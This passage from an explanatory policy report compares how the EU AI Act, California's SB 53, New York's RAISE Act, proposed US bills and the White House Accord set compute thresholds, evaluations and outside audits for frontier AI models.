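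Anthropic supported a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point when California was debating SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. The proposal is more credible because it would cover more of Anthropic's own models.

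A tenfold reduction in the threshold would soon be out of date. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁵ in about 15 months. At MIRI's estimate of sixtyfold, the same drop will take about seven months. Legislators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would bring in more small developers whose models are far behind the frontier. SB 53 limits that burden by placing its main duties on companies with high revenue.

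California must review its definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The state's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Department of Technology to look for definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a developer know before training whether the law will cover it. These criteria favour definitions based on compute. A capability index fails the last criterion because it is available only after post-training. The department accepted public comments for this review only until 1 June, six months before McCandlish released Anthropic's figures.

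The European rules handle this problem better. They count the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which SB 53's definition does not mention, and the Commission can designate a powerful model that used little compute. American legislators could use a low compute threshold to decide which large companies must test their models, then base the required safeguards on the results. A developer would still know in advance that it had to test, and a more efficient training method would not exempt a dangerous model from the strictest duties.

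Compute thresholds also matter for proposed international agreements, many of which depend on inspectors finding the computers that could train a dangerous model. backslashN worries that Anthropic's figures are bad news for such plans, because smaller training runs are easier to hide. Whether they are depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require, and McCandlish did not give a figure for any individual model.

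### Federal review and the three bills

No federal law requires American developers to forecast a frontier model's abilities or have it audited. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order under which the government can review powerful models before release. PPC Land reported that the order allows 30 days for this review, down from 90 in an earlier draft. Fortune (2026) described the plan as a voluntary collaboration with the companies. Thirty days is enough for most of the automated tests in a dangerous-capability assessment, but probably not for a new uplift trial.

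Members of Congress have since proposed three stronger measures, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (4 December 2026). All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations, and let the government block a dangerous model. States could keep their own stricter laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the mildest of the bills, because its revised version has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before they release an advanced model. Companies would then have to pass evaluations instead of just reporting the results, and the regulator would need to decide what counts as passing.

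The SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models harm third parties through actions nobody intended, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Such a limit would be the strongest legal reason yet to forecast capabilities, because developers would need to know before a training run whether the resulting model was likely to exceed it. The limit would also require an agreed measure of capability, and the dispute between Pachocki and Kaplan shows that the industry is far from having one. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months.

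### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
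2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the company's teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The Accord set no deadlines at first. In December, the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have the board committee meet by the same date. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

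This arrangement resembles what Brundage and colleagues recommend, with internal and outside auditors who both report to the board. But the arrangement creates no new legal duty. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. A company that hired nobody by the deadline would face no fine under the Accord, though it would risk embarrassment and perhaps stricter laws.

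The Accord also leaves the auditor's job largely undefined. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises it for not stating who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might buy a few weeks of AAL-1 testing on a single product, while the other gives auditors months of access to staff and records. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, published methods and independent checks on the auditors' work.

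Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from a rule that favoured accredited firms. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, also calls for rules. It openly acknowledges that A-LIGN has a commercial interest, because a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. The gap both firms describe is still real. The main risk in their remedy is that accreditation could reward experience with company paperwork over skill in testing models. Desai accepts that technical evaluators and assurance professionals are both necessary, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything.

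Each company writes its own minimum internal standards, due in January, so they may differ as much as the audits do. The signatories have promised to meet regularly to develop common standards. They could begin by requiring each auditor to publish its access, scope and fee arrangements, which would take little time and let outsiders see how much the audits differ.

### What the standards bodies have published

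Laws often leave technical detail to formal standards bodies, but these bodies have so far concentrated on how organisations manage AI. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary guidance on identifying, measuring and managing risks. Its draft AI 800-1 (second version, January 2025) is more relevant here because it recommends that developers of powerful models anticipate misuse before building them. NIST has also issued draft guidance on automated benchmarks.

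ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation controls its use of AI. Companies can be certified as meeting it, and ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for the firms that certify them. A certificate is evidence that the company has a process rather than a finding about a model, so a developer could hold one without any outsider having measured its model's hacking ability.

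The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the AI Act. The European Commission asked them to cover "high-risk" uses, such as AI in hiring or medical devices, rather than how to evaluate general-purpose models. They missed their original deadline of April 2025, and their draft on quality management, prEN 18286, went out for public comment that October. Providers of general-purpose models can rely on the Code of Practice until a suitable European standard exists.

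None of these documents specifies how to score a capability forecast, how large a safety margin should be, or how often an auditor's methods must detect a known flaw. The table compares what each regime requires as of early December 2026.

| Regime | Who is covered | Forecast | Evaluations | Outside check | Result of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Models presumed to have systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, and others the Commission designates; the Code binds only signatories | Under the Code, an estimate of when the company will exceed its highest risk tier so far | State-of-the-art tests, including adversarial ones; the Code names four risks | Under the Code, yes, with two exceptions; the Commission can also test models | Fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
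| California's SB 53 | Developers that have trained or begun training a model above 10²⁶ FLOP; main duties above $500 million in revenue | None | The company's own choice, which it must describe | Not required; the company discloses any outsider's role | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same compute and revenue limits | None | The company's own choice, which it must describe | Not required | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
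| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | None | Monitoring of capabilities and alignment, with no named tests | An auditor hired by 31 December 2026; scope undefined | No legal penalty |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Frontier developers | Nothing in force | Federal evaluations, without binding safety standards | A new federal regulator | The government could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Developers of advanced models | Nothing in force | Evaluations before release | Federal approval | The government could block a dangerous model |
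| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Frontier developers | Nothing in force, though limits on growth would make one necessary in practice | Federal evaluations | Government evaluators inside companies | The government could block a dangerous model; liability for harm to third parties |
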